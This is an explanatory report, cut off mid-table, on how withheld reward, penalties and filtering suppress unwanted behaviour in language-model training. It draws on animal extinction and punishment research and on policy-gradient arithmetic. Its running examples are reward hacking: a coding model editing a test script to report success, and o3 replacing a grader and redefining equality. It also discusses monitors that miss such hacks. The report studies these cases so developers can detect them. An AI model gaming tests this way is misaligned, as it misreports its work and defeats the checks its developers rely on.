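# Withheld Reward, Penalty and Filtering as Ways to Suppress Unwanted Model Behavior

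## Three ways to treat an unwanted output in training

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write working code. During this further training, the model also produces outputs the developer does not want. The developer has three basic choices: give the unwanted output no reward, give it a negative reward, or keep it out of training altogether.

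A model might be trained to repair software on tasks that each consist of a code repository with a bug, a description of the bug, and a set of tests that fail on the broken code and pass once the code is right. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers usually build such tasks from old bugs in public repositories because the correct fix already exists. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, a program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one attempt, the model never finds the bug but receives a reward of 1 because it edits the script that runs the tests to report success whatever the code does.

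*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI's model o3 replacing the function that graded a programming problem with one that always returned a perfect score. On another task, o3 redefined the equality operator so that comparing its answer with the correct one always returned true. These were evaluations, so o3 could not earn any training reward, but METR takes them as evidence of habits that o3 acquired in training.

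Reward hacking is the general name for earning high reward without doing what the task was meant to elicit. It happens because the reward is a stand-in for what the developer cares about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common stand-ins, such as user ratings for helpfulness and passing tests for working code. Reward hacking doesn't always look like cheating. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a scoring model to favor a "Nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to give higher marks to outputs that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the chatbots trained with it began to mention goblins often.

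Now suppose the coding model makes eight attempts at the same task. Three repair the bug, four fail honestly, and one tampers with the tests. A developer who can spot the tampering has these options:

| Attempt | No intervention | Withheld reward | Penalty | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the bug (3 attempts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails honestly (4 attempts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampers with the tests (1 attempt) | 1 | 0 | −1 | removed |

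With no intervention, training reinforces the tampering just as it reinforces a real repair. Withholding reward gives the tampering attempt the same score as an honest failure, and a penalty gives it a lower score. Filtering leaves the attempt without a score, and training proceeds as if the model had made only seven attempts.

Detecting the tampering requires a monitor, a program or second model that flags unwanted attempts during training. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy for coding agents, tests three kinds of detection: extra tests that the agent never sees, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. Every treatment in the table depends on the monitor, because a tampering attempt it misses keeps its reward of 1. False alarms also cause problems, because an honest repair flagged by mistake loses its reward,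 receives −1 or is removed from the training data, depending on the treatment. METR's detection methods raised so many false alarms that its staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

### What training changes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

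$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because probabilities sum to 1, any probability one output loses goes to other outputs. Because $e^z$ is never zero, a token with a finite logit always has a probability above zero.

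In this view, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps each situation to a distribution over actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) applies this to language models by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole output as the action. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during reinforcement learning. A coding agent's rollout can be long, since the model issues commands, reads the results and continues until it gives a final answer. Each of the eight attempts in the table is one rollout. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute the logits.

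Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example outputs that the developer has collected. Training raises the probability of each token in these outputs, given the tokens before it. Plain SFT has no way to mark an example as bad, so the developer can only include it in the dataset or leave it out.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a rollout, which is its own attempt at a task, and a program or another model scores the rollout with a single number, the reward. Training then makes well-scored rollouts more likely and badly scored ones less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which every token in a rollout receives the same reward. In the tampering rollout, the sensible file-reading at the start would therefore receive the same reward as the edit to the test script.

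The scale of the reward is a convention. Zhu and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, whereas the coding example above gives 1 and 0. Many algorithms subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward before the update, so the effect of a zero depends on the baseline. A rollout becomes more likely if the difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

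Many recent experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt, the model produces a group of rollouts, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The standard version also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards, so a rollout's score relative to the rest of the group matters more than its raw score. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the comparison favors none of them. GRPO is attractive partly because it is cheaper to run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO does without the critic, a second model typically as large as the policy, and estimates the baseline from the group's scores instead.

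Preference training uses pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

These methods also differ in where the outputs come from. The reinforcement learning described above is on-policy, meaning it trains on what the model currently produces. If the model never tampers during training, there is no tampering rollout to score zero or penalize. SFT and much preference training use a fixed dataset that people or other models may have written. Such a dataset can contain tricks the model would never have found on its own, and SFT would teach them.

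Rejection sampling combines the two. The model writes a batch of candidate outputs for each prompt (Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical), and a scoring model ranks them. SFT then trains the model on the best ones, so the rejected candidates don't affect the weights.

### The three treatments and what they are not

**Withheld reward** means that the developer gives a score of zero to unwanted outputs that the model samples and a positive score to good ones. The positive scores are necessary because there is no training signal if every output scores zero.

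A low reward can still train the model to tamper. Suppose the grader also gives 0.3 for tidy formatting, and the tampering rollout keeps that 0.3 after losing its credit for the tests. On a hard task where every honest attempt is untidy and scores 0, the tampering rollout has the best score in its group, so GRPO makes it more likely even though the developer cut its reward by more than two thirds.

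Developers can also withhold reward without deliberately scoring the bad output. METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring code instead of punishing the model. After the patch, the exploit no longer passes the tests, so it receives the same reward as any other failed attempt.

**Penalty** means that the developer gives the unwanted output a negative reward, or adds a term to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) to lower the output's probability directly. The loss term also works on a fixed dataset, because it requires only the text of the bad output, whoever wrote it.

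Developers often use "penalty" more loosely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a coding model's rollouts for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix online, and applies a "token-level penalty" to reduce their reward. Whether such a deduction is a penalty in the strict sense depends on the final score. If it lowers a pass from 1 to 0, it only withholds the reward.

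A penalty marks one output as bad without supplying a replacement. The probability that output loses shifts to other outputs, but the penalty doesn't specify which ones. A model penalized many times may well refuse, but a refusal is a separate output, in which the model writes that it will not do what the user asked. Developers can train refusals with examples or positive rewards, which give the model something specific to say.

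**Filtering** removes unwanted outputs or documents so that they contribute nothing to the training update. In GRPO, the developer has to drop the tampering rollout before computing the group average, because otherwise its score still shifts the advantages of the other seven. Developers can also filter before reinforcement learning, by removing documents from the pretraining data.

Filtering outputs differs from filtering tasks, and the same project may do both. The Qwen Team also discards tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that do not match the instructions, which removes every attempt at those tasks, good or bad.

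The word "filter" is also ambiguous because people use it for blocks at deployment. A finished product may check each output and hold back the ones it flags. A coding agent runs inside a harness, the ordinary code that carries out the model's commands, and Gui notes that harnesses commonly ask the user to approve any command outside an allowed list. Such a block can work well, but it doesn't change the policy. The model still tries to edit the test script just as often, and the harness stops it.

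Forbidding a behavior in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged. METR tried this with o3 by adding lines such as "Please do not cheat" to a task description. Such an instruction changes the policy's input, so any effect on the output lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt.

### Three outcomes that look the same in a test

Suppose the developer applies one of the treatments, then tests the model on 100 new tasks and finds no tampering. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with three quite different states of the model.

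In the best case, the model can no longer produce the behavior in practice. Softmax rules out a probability of exactly zero, so a reasonable practical standard is that no prompt brings the tampering out, no realistic number of samples contains it, and teaching it again takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Observing 100 tasks without tampering is far from enough to establish this.

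The behavior may instead be available but unlikely. Zhu and colleagues use a measure for wanted behavior that carries over neatly. Pass@k is the fraction of problems for which at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct, so a model can look weak on a single attempt and strong on 256. The same arithmetic applies to tampering. If each attempt tampers with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is

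$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model produces the unwanted output in an average of one in a thousand attempts, a test of 100 attempts will find no cases about 90% of the time. A million attempts by users would produce about a thousand cases.

The sampling settings used in a test can also hide outputs that the model could still produce. When Zhu and colleagues evaluated one of their models, they allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This is a common setting, but it excludes a token ranked 21st even though the model still gives that token some probability. The token can reappear under different sampling settings without any further training.

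The behavior may also be unlikely only in some settings. A larger test does not help if it draws on the same kind of task, because 100,000 more attempts could show no tampering while another kind of task produces it every time. METR's figures for o3 show how much the setting can matter, even with no treatment involved. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs across one suite of software tasks, but on one task from another suite it eventually found reward hacking in every run. METR offers as one possible reason that o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second suite. Rogero cites a case at Anthropic that fits this third state more closely, in which further training on human feedback removed bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

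If tampering is gone, the developer can stop worrying about it. If it is only rare, it may return with heavy use or a little renewed reward, and if it depends on the setting, it may return with the next new kind of task. The question for the rest of this report is which of these states a developer gets from withheld reward, from a penalty and from filtering. The oldest evidence comes from research on animals, where psychologists study withheld reward as extinction and penalties as punishment.

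## Extinction and punishment in animals

Psychologists study rewarded behavior through operant conditioning, in which they control what follows an animal's actions. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat in a small chamber can press a lever to get food pellets. Psychologists call the pellet a reinforcer because it makes pressing more frequent. Most experiments reward only some presses. Under one common schedule, a pellet becomes available about every 30 seconds and the presses in between earn nothing, which keeps the rat pressing at a steady rate.

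In extinction, the lever stays in place but pressing it no longer produces food, and over a few sessions the rat presses less and less. In positive punishment, pressing produces something aversive, such as a brief shock to the feet. "Positive" means only that the experimenter adds something, and the food usually continues. In negative punishment, or omission, the rat loses food that would have arrived if it hadn't pressed. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner published an early example in 1938. He gave a rat pellets from time to time, but never within fifteen seconds of a press, so pressing delayed the food. The rat went from about twelve presses a minute to about one in 75 minutes, but the next day it was pressing a good deal more again.

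| Procedure | Does the reward continue? | Does the experimenter add anything aversive? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No |
| Positive punishment | Yes, usually for the same response | Yes |
| Negative punishment (omission) | Yes, but only if the animal holds back | No |
| Punishment during extinction | No | Yes |

Many of the early experiments combined punishment with extinction. Their results are harder to interpret, because pressing then declines for two reasons at once.

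### The early dispute over punishment

By the early 1930s Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect held that consequences drive learning, had decided that reward strengthens a response directly, while punishment only makes behavior more variable. The evidence for this was thin. Estes recalled in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967) that it came almost entirely from punishments that caused little or no pain, usually just an indication that an answer was wrong.

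Skinner's experiments of 1938 also suggested that punishment suppresses a response only temporarily. He thought of a trained rat as holding a reserve of responses, the number it would still make if no more food came, and of extinction as emptying that reserve. If punishment were the reverse of reward, each punished press should remove further responses from the reserve. To test this, Skinner used a lever that slapped the rat's paws on the way down. Two groups of four rats learned to press for food and then went through two hours of extinction on each of two days. For one group, the lever slapped at every press during the first ten minutes. Those rats pressed much less for a while, but by the end of the second day the two groups had made practically the same number of presses.

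Skinner concluded that the slap caused an emotional state that temporarily suppressed feeding behavior but left the reserve of responses intact. The missing lever presses occurred once that state wore off. In another test, he continued to deliver a pellet every four minutes and added a slap between pellets. The response rate dropped noticeably on only one of four days. He acknowledged that the slap was mild but doubted that a stronger punisher would reveal a true opposite of reward.

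In experiments published in 1944, William Estes tried a stronger punishment, electric shock, and found that it reliably suppressed behavior. The suppression was stronger and lasted longer when the shock was more intense or the punished period was longer. Because of these results, he believed for a while that punishment was the opposite of reward.

He changed his mind because the rats' pressing recovered after the shocks stopped. In one experiment, a control group and one experimental group had an hour of training with food every four minutes, and a second experimental group had five hours. All the rats then had forty minutes of extinction, during which every press by the experimental rats produced a shock. Four daily hours of extinction without shocks followed. The control rats pressed less each day, while the experimental rats pressed more once the shocks stopped. The group with five hours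 of training eventually pressed more than the controls, though its longer training means the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, if shock had merely sped up extinction, pressing shouldn't have risen in either experimental group.

Estes thought the cause was fear of the setting. He and Skinner had shown in 1941 that a signal that regularly comes before an unavoidable shock will stop a rat from working for food. In a punishment experiment the lever and the chamber also come before the shock, so they should become frightening too. Estes punished two groups of rats for ten minutes, then put one group back in the chambers for two periods of an hour each with the levers removed. These rats could get over their fear of the chamber without pressing a lever. When the levers returned, they recovered from punishment much faster than the rats that had stayed out.

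Severe, prolonged punishment was harder to explain this way, because it could delay recovery indefinitely. Estes at first supposed that the rats had also learned a rival response, such as backing away from the lever. By 1967 he considered this the weak part of his theory. Nobody had observed the avoidance learning directly, and rats usually learn to avoid shock far more slowly than they stop a punished response. Dunham (1971) likewise found no direct evidence that a rival response develops during punishment, or that it causes the decline. Estes instead proposed that pain and fear inhibit the hunger system that keeps the response going. Punishment should then work less well on a response that the animal makes to escape a shock, and might even strengthen it, because fear supports that response.

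Nathan Azrin and William Holz reframed the dispute in a 1966 review chapter. *Extinction and Punishment*, a set of University of Idaho course slides, gives their definition of a punisher as a stimulus that, when delivered immediately after a particular response, makes that response less probable in future. The definition does not include fear or pain. The strength and duration of the suppression depend on how the experimenter delivers the punisher.

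The intensity of punishment explains much of the disagreement between Skinner and Estes. Solomon (1964) reports that as shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, it first only arouses the animal, then suppresses the response temporarily, then partially, then completely. Skinner's slap probably belongs near the weak end of this range. Timing also matters, because a late punisher may follow an action other than the one it was meant to punish. Delay weakens reward too. Skinner found that a two-second delay between press and pellet cut the pellet's effect by about a third.

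Azrin and Holz also stressed that a punisher which only slows a response can stop it altogether if another, unpunished response earns the same reward. The effect of punishment also depends on the reward. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* (2014), rats that had worked for sucrose cut back much more under punishment than rats that had worked for cocaine. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* (2024) compared rewards that depend on the number of presses with rewards that depend on elapsed time, and reported that the schedule also affects resistance to punishment.

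Punishment and reward are also alike in that their effects can be temporary. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, points out that a single reinforcer raises responding only for a while. He cites Azrin and Holz, among others, for the finding that severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects.

Azrin and Holz attributed the recovery Estes saw to the loss of a signal. His rats had been shocked only when food was no longer coming, so the shock could have signaled that pressing was useless, and the rats would try the lever again once it was removed. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three groups, two of which received shocks while they were still earning food. Food then stopped for all three, and the experimenters introduced and removed the shocks in different orders. They found some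 evidence of signaling in the group first shocked after food had stopped, as in the arrangement Azrin and Holz had described. All the other changes in responding were consistent with shock simply being aversive. Shahan and colleagues accept that punishment is often temporary, but they reject the inference that reward must therefore work differently, because it depends on the assumption that reward directly strengthens a response. Estes had come to a similar view in 1967, when he decided he had been looking for "the wrong kind of symmetry."

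### Why extinction is not erasure

Responses come back after ordinary extinction too, with no punishment involved. A well-known mathematical theory of learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model, has trouble with this. It describes Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, for example that a tone predicts a shock. The strength of the association is a number $V$. For a single cue, each trial changes it by

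$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The value of $\lambda$ is 1 when the shock follows the tone and 0 when it does not. With $\alpha = 0.2$, ten pairings raise $V$ from 0 to about 0.89. Ten presentations of the tone alone bring it down to about 0.10, and ten more to about 0.01.

The equation contains no other record of the past, so enough extinction should return an animal to its state before learning. A change of room or a week's rest should not revive the response, and relearning should take as long as the original learning did. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) identifies this prediction that extinction is unlearning as the model's main weakness. Five recovery effects contradict it, and four of them also occur in people playing simple computer games or pressing buttons for points.

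Renewal is the return of a suppressed response in a different setting. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 rats to press for food in chamber A. Half then went through extinction in A and half in chamber B, which had a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Every rat then spent ten minutes in each chamber, with no food in either. Rats trained in A and extinguished in B pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B, an effect called ABA renewal. Renewal did not require a return to the chamber where pressing had earned food, since rats that had both training and extinction in A pressed 67% more in B than in A. All 16 rats in each group pressed more outside the extinction chamber than inside it.

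More extinction sessions did not reduce renewal. In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave one group of rats twelve extinction sessions and another group four. The twelve-session group pressed less overall, but leaving the extinction chamber raised their pressing by as much as it did in the four-session group. In a third experiment, renewal also occurred when training, extinction and testing took place in three different chambers. Renewal is less dependable outside lever pressing. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), rats that had learned that a cue predicted sucrose showed clear renewal when returned to the original setting, but not when tested in a new one.

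Extinguished behavior can return in some detail. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), rats had a row of levers, and only the middle one earned a reward. The rats settled into a pattern centered on that lever, and extinction then made their choices more variable. When they returned to the training chamber, the old pattern briefly reappeared.

Spontaneous recovery requires only time. In *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026), university students played a computer game in which they clicked a mouse to shoot at enemy vehicles. They fired more than 100 shots a minute while shooting worked, and their rate fell below 20 when it stopped working. After a 48-hour break, they fired more than 40 shots a minute, although shooting still did nothing.

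Reinstatement is the return of a response after the animal receives the original reward or shock again, regardless of what it does. In *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017) taught rats that a signal predicted shock, then presented the signal alone until it lost its effect. The rats later learned to avoid shock by moving. Exposing them to shock again restored the signal's influence on this avoidance.

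Reacquisition, or relearning a response once it is rewarded again, is usually faster after extinction than the original learning. In a 2007 experiment by Woods and Bouton, rats that could earn an occasional pellet during extinction relearned more slowly when regular food returned than rats that could not. This suggests that the speed of relearning doesn't depend only on how much of the original association is left, because otherwise the extra pellets should have helped.

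Resurgence is the return of an older response when a newer one is no longer rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues had 80 students defend a stretch of the Spanish coast from enemy planes by clicking an on-screen key. Then the first key stopped working and a second one worked instead. For the test, the experimenters either disabled the second key, imposed a 48-hour break, did both or did neither, with 20 students in each group. Over the four test trials, clicks on the first key, which still did not work, rose in every group except the one with neither change. They rose most in the group with both changes, by roughly the sum of the two separate effects. On the first test trial, the students whose second key had been disabled showed no clear resurgence, probably because they had not yet found out that it no longer worked.

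### Bouton's account of inhibition

Mark Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the original learning largely intact and adds a new tendency to withhold the response. This inhibition is tied to the setting where the animal learned it, while the original learning carries over more easily to other settings. The response therefore returns outside the extinction chamber, where the inhibition is weaker or absent.

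"Setting" here includes time and recent rewards as well as physical surroundings. As time passes, the present no longer resembles the extinction sessions, which accounts for spontaneous recovery. Recent rewards matter because a rat receives pellets steadily during training and none during extinction. When pellets return, the rat is back in a situation like training, and the inhibition it learned without food no longer applies. This also explains Woods and Bouton's result, because rats that earned occasional pellets during extinction had already learned to hold back with some food around.

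The full Rescorla-Wagner model can explain some renewal because it lets several cues share the prediction. The extinction chamber acquires negative strength of its own, which protects the lever's association from complete loss. But this implies that the chamber suppresses whatever the animal does there, and Bouton and Schepers found a more specific effect in 2015. Their rats earned food for one response in chamber A and were punished for it in chamber B, with the chambers reversed for a second response, so both chambers had the same overall history of food and shock. At test, each response returned only in the chamber where it had originally earned food. The inhibition seems to attach to a particular response in a particular place.

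The account's weak point is its flexibility. Gershman and colleagues complain that nobody has settled what makes up a context or when a new one begins, so almost any recovery can be attributed to a change of context after the fact. In their own model, the animal groups its experiences by inferred hidden causes. If shocks stop abruptly, a new cause is the most plausible explanation, so the animal forms a new memory instead of revising the old one.

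This model also allows for exceptions. Experimenters have found that rats and people show less fear at a later test if they are shown a fear signal once, between ten minutes and an hour before extinction begins. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the reminder makes the old cause seem active again, so extinction then revises the old memory. If so, whether extinction erases anything depends on the conditions.

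### The two treatments side by side

Until recently, most evidence on recovery after extinction and after punishment came from separate experiments with different amounts of training. Broomer and Bouton (2023) tested both treatments in the same experiments.

The first experiment used 32 male rats. All of them pressed for food in chamber A for six daily half-hour sessions, then moved to chamber B for four more. The twelve rats in the punished group kept earning pellets on the same schedule, but about every 90 seconds a press also produced a half-second shock of 0.5 milliamperes. The eight rats in the extinction group received no pellets and no shocks. The other twelve were yoked controls, which also kept earning food. Each received a shock whenever its partner in the punished group did, regardless of what it was doing.

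The yoked controls test whether fear of the chamber explains the drop in pressing. If shocks in chamber B were enough to stop a rat from pressing, the yoked rats should have stopped too. They slowed down at first, but by the last session they were pressing about as much as at the end of training. The punished rats therefore pressed less mainly because their own presses brought the shocks. Extinction reduced pressing faster on the first day, but punishment reduced it more later on.

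The rats then spent ten minutes in each chamber with no food and no shocks. Punished and extinguished rats both pressed more in A than in B, by about the same amount. The yoked rats pressed equally in both. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the treatments, and a stronger shock might have given a different result. The results show no sign that punishment protects against the return of pressing when the setting changes.

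A second experiment tested the effect of time. Sixteen rats received either extinction or punishment in a single chamber, spent seven days in their home cages and returned for a session without food or shock. Both groups pressed more in the first minute back than in the last minute of treatment, again by similar amounts. Broomer and Bouton excluded one rat from this experiment, and another from the next, for unusually high pressing throughout the punishment phase, so their results describe rats whose pressing was suppressed by punishment.

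The treatments had different effects in the third experiment, which also used sixteen rats. After punishment or extinction, pressing the lever earned rewards again on the original schedule for three daily sessions, with no shocks. Rats that had undergone extinction relearned lever pressing much faster than they had first learned it. Punished rats relearned it at about their original pace, with no clear difference.

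Broomer and Bouton explain the difference by what the rats had learned to do around food. Punished rats had learned to hold back while food was still available, so the return of ordinary rewarded training changed little for them beyond the absence of shock. For extinguished rats, the return of food was a larger change, because they had learned to hold back in its absence. This explanation fits a 2020 omission experiment by Rey and colleagues, in which free pellets at test revived responding more after extinction than after omission. The omission animals had also learned to hold back while food was arriving. Broomer and Bouton reject the alternative that punishment suppresses behavior more strongly, because stronger suppression should also have reduced recovery in the first two experiments.

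The explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't prove it. In the third experiment, punished rats pressed less than extinguished rats by the end of treatment. A rat that rarely presses also takes longer to discover that pressing is safe and rewarded again, which would slow its relearning regardless of what it had learned about food. An experiment to separate these possibilities would need groups with equal suppression at the start of relearning.

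### Relapse to drugs

Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, note that people usually give up a drug because of the harm it does to their lives, while it still works and they can still get it. Punishment is therefore a closer model of quitting than extinction. In the experiments they review, rats learn to press for alcohol or cocaine in one chamber and stop in another, either because the drug no longer comes or because some presses also bring a shock. When the rats return to the first chamber, they start pressing again after both treatments, even though presses now bring neither drug nor shock.

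Relapse after extinction and relapse after punishment can have partly different causes in the brain. Marchant and colleagues report that temporarily silencing the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in motivation, reduced relapse to alcohol after either treatment. With cocaine, silencing the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in learning about both threats and rewards, reduced relapse after extinction but increased it after punishment. A plausible reason for the increase is that the amygdala helps suppress punished responses.

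### Fear of the setting and other side effects

A rat that stops pressing a lever after a shock may have learned that pressing brings shocks, or it may simply be afraid of the chamber, and the drop in pressing looks the same either way. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, concluded that an aversive event suppresses a response more when the response causes the event, which suggests that fear of the setting is only part of the explanation.

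Marchant and colleagues describe a later experiment with two levers, only one of which brought shocks. In the first sessions, the rats froze when either lever appeared, a standard sign of fear. As training went on, they froze less and pressed the safe lever more, while pressing on the punished lever stayed low. General fear was a temporary side effect in this experiment, but it may not fade under the severe, prolonged shocks that suppressed responding indefinitely in some of Estes's rats.

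Punishment can also become less effective when it is poorly timed. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (2018) identifies a common flaw in experiments where the same press produces both shock and food. The rat is shocked immediately and eats a moment later, so the shock comes to signal food and becomes less aversive.

Extinction also has unpleasant effects. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Azrin (1981) recalled that in work he had published in 1966, extinction produced physical aggression, and that the amount depended on how much food the animal had earned before and on its social history. Some objections to punishment may be weaker than textbooks suggest. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (2023), an article that defends the use of shock in treatment and so is not a neutral source, cites a review by Fontes and Shahan that found little empirical support for many standard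 objections.

Some individuals barely respond to punishment. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), 167 people earned points by clicking on two planets, and then clicking on one of them also began to bring punishment. Some learned to avoid that planet, but others kept clicking on it. In a study of rats, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (2019), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues trace such persistence to a failure to learn which action brings the punishment. Their results suggest that it need not come from indifference to pain or an unusual appetite for the reward.

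## When zero reward and negative reward are the same signal

In reinforcement learning, a penalty and a withheld reward are both numbers, unlike a shock and a missing food pellet, which are different events for a rat. Many algorithms can convert a reward of 0 into a negative value before updating the weights. Whether a zero acts like a penalty or like no score at all depends on the baseline and on the rewards the other rollouts earned.

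### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the policy's average reward. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ for some prompt and $r(y)$ is its reward, the average is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which to change the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. The rewards don't depend on the weights, and calculus gives $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

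$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over outputs drawn from the policy, which a developer can estimate from a handful of rollouts. Each rollout contributes its reward multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the direction that makes that rollout more likely. A baseline $b$ changes the formula to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

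With no baseline, a rollout that scores 0 contributes nothing to the update, as if the developer had filtered it out. If the baseline is an average reward of 0.4, the same rollout has an advantage of −0.4, so the update makes it less likely, as a penalty would.

Surprisingly, the two versions give the same update on average. As Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the baseline adds only $b$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, and that average is zero because probabilities always sum to 1:

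$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A policy with only two outputs shows where the difference goes. The good output has probability $p$ and earns 1, the bad one earns 0, and training adjusts the gap between their logits. Widening the gap slightly raises the log-probability of the good output at rate $1-p$ and lowers that of the bad one at rate $p$. The average update to the gap is therefore

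$$\underbrace{p\,(1-b)(1-p)}_{\text{good rollouts}} + \underbrace{(1-p)(0-b)(-p)}_{\text{bad rollouts}} = p(1-p),$$

and $b$ cancels. If $p$ is 0.8, the total is 0.16. Without a baseline, all of it comes from making good rollouts more likely. With the average reward of 0.8 as the baseline, 0.032 comes from the good rollouts and 0.128 from making the bad ones less likely. The bad output loses the same amount of probability either way, because whatever the good output gains has to come from somewhere.

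Developers use a baseline because it makes updates less noisy when they can sample only a few rollouts. The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout it is applied to, and a group average violates this because it includes the rollout's own reward. Han and Hu show that, for a group of $G$ rollouts, this only multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, which the developer can offset with a slightly larger step size.

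### Why a fixed dataset is different

The cancellation only works if the rollouts come from the current policy. Suppose training uses a fixed dataset in which half the examples are the good output and half are the bad one. With no baseline, the update to the logit gap is $0.5(1-p)$, which shrinks as the policy improves. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is 0.25 for any $p$. Once the good output has a probability of 99%, the update is fifty times larger with the baseline than without it.

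In on-policy training, a bad output that has become rare seldom appears in the rollouts, so training mostly stops lowering its probability. When the output is in a dataset, training keeps encountering it however rarely the model would produce it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a dataset whose examples score 1 or −1. The training objective can rise without limit if the probability of even one bad example falls toward zero, and without safeguards the model eventually degenerates. Removing the bad examples turns the method into supervised fine-tuning, which is stable, but the model then learns nothing from the mistakes.

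Le Roux and colleagues also show that a negative baseline pulls the policy toward the distribution that produced the data, while a positive one pushes it away. Both effects vanish when that distribution is the policy itself. So on a fixed dataset, giving an example zero reward is the same as filtering it out if there is no baseline, but penalizes it if the baseline is positive.

Arnal et al. conclude in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy training can safely use both good and bad examples, while off-policy training does better with more emphasis on the good ones. A developer can add this emphasis by lowering the baseline. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) connect baseline shifts in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* to pessimism, an established principle of being cautious, when learning from fixed data, about outputs the data barely cover.

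Most reinforcement learning for language models is slightly off-policy too. Han and Hu point out that developers often generate rollouts with one program and train with another, which computes slightly different probabilities. The rollouts may also come from a policy that is a few updates old. Developers correct for this by weighting each rollout, or each token, by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, usually capping extreme ratios. With capped ratios and no baseline, adding the same constant to every reward does change the average update. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, although capping the ratios token by token can still leave a bias.

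### The arithmetic of GRPO

In symbols, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$, with the standard deviation (std) as the measure of spread, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When there are only two possible scores, GRPO's advantages depend on which rollouts get the higher score, not on the size of the gap. For example, a group of four rollouts might contain two correct answers, which score 1, and two wrong ones. If wrong answers score 0, the rewards are (1, 1, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If wrong answers score −1, the rewards are (1, 1, −1, −1), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both give advantages of (+1, +1, −1, −1), so the updates are identical. A score of −100 for wrong answers would also give these advantages.

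Now suppose the four rollouts are one correct answer, two honest failures and one detected hack. The developer can score the hack 0 or −1:

| Rewards | Correct answer | Honest failures | Detected hack |
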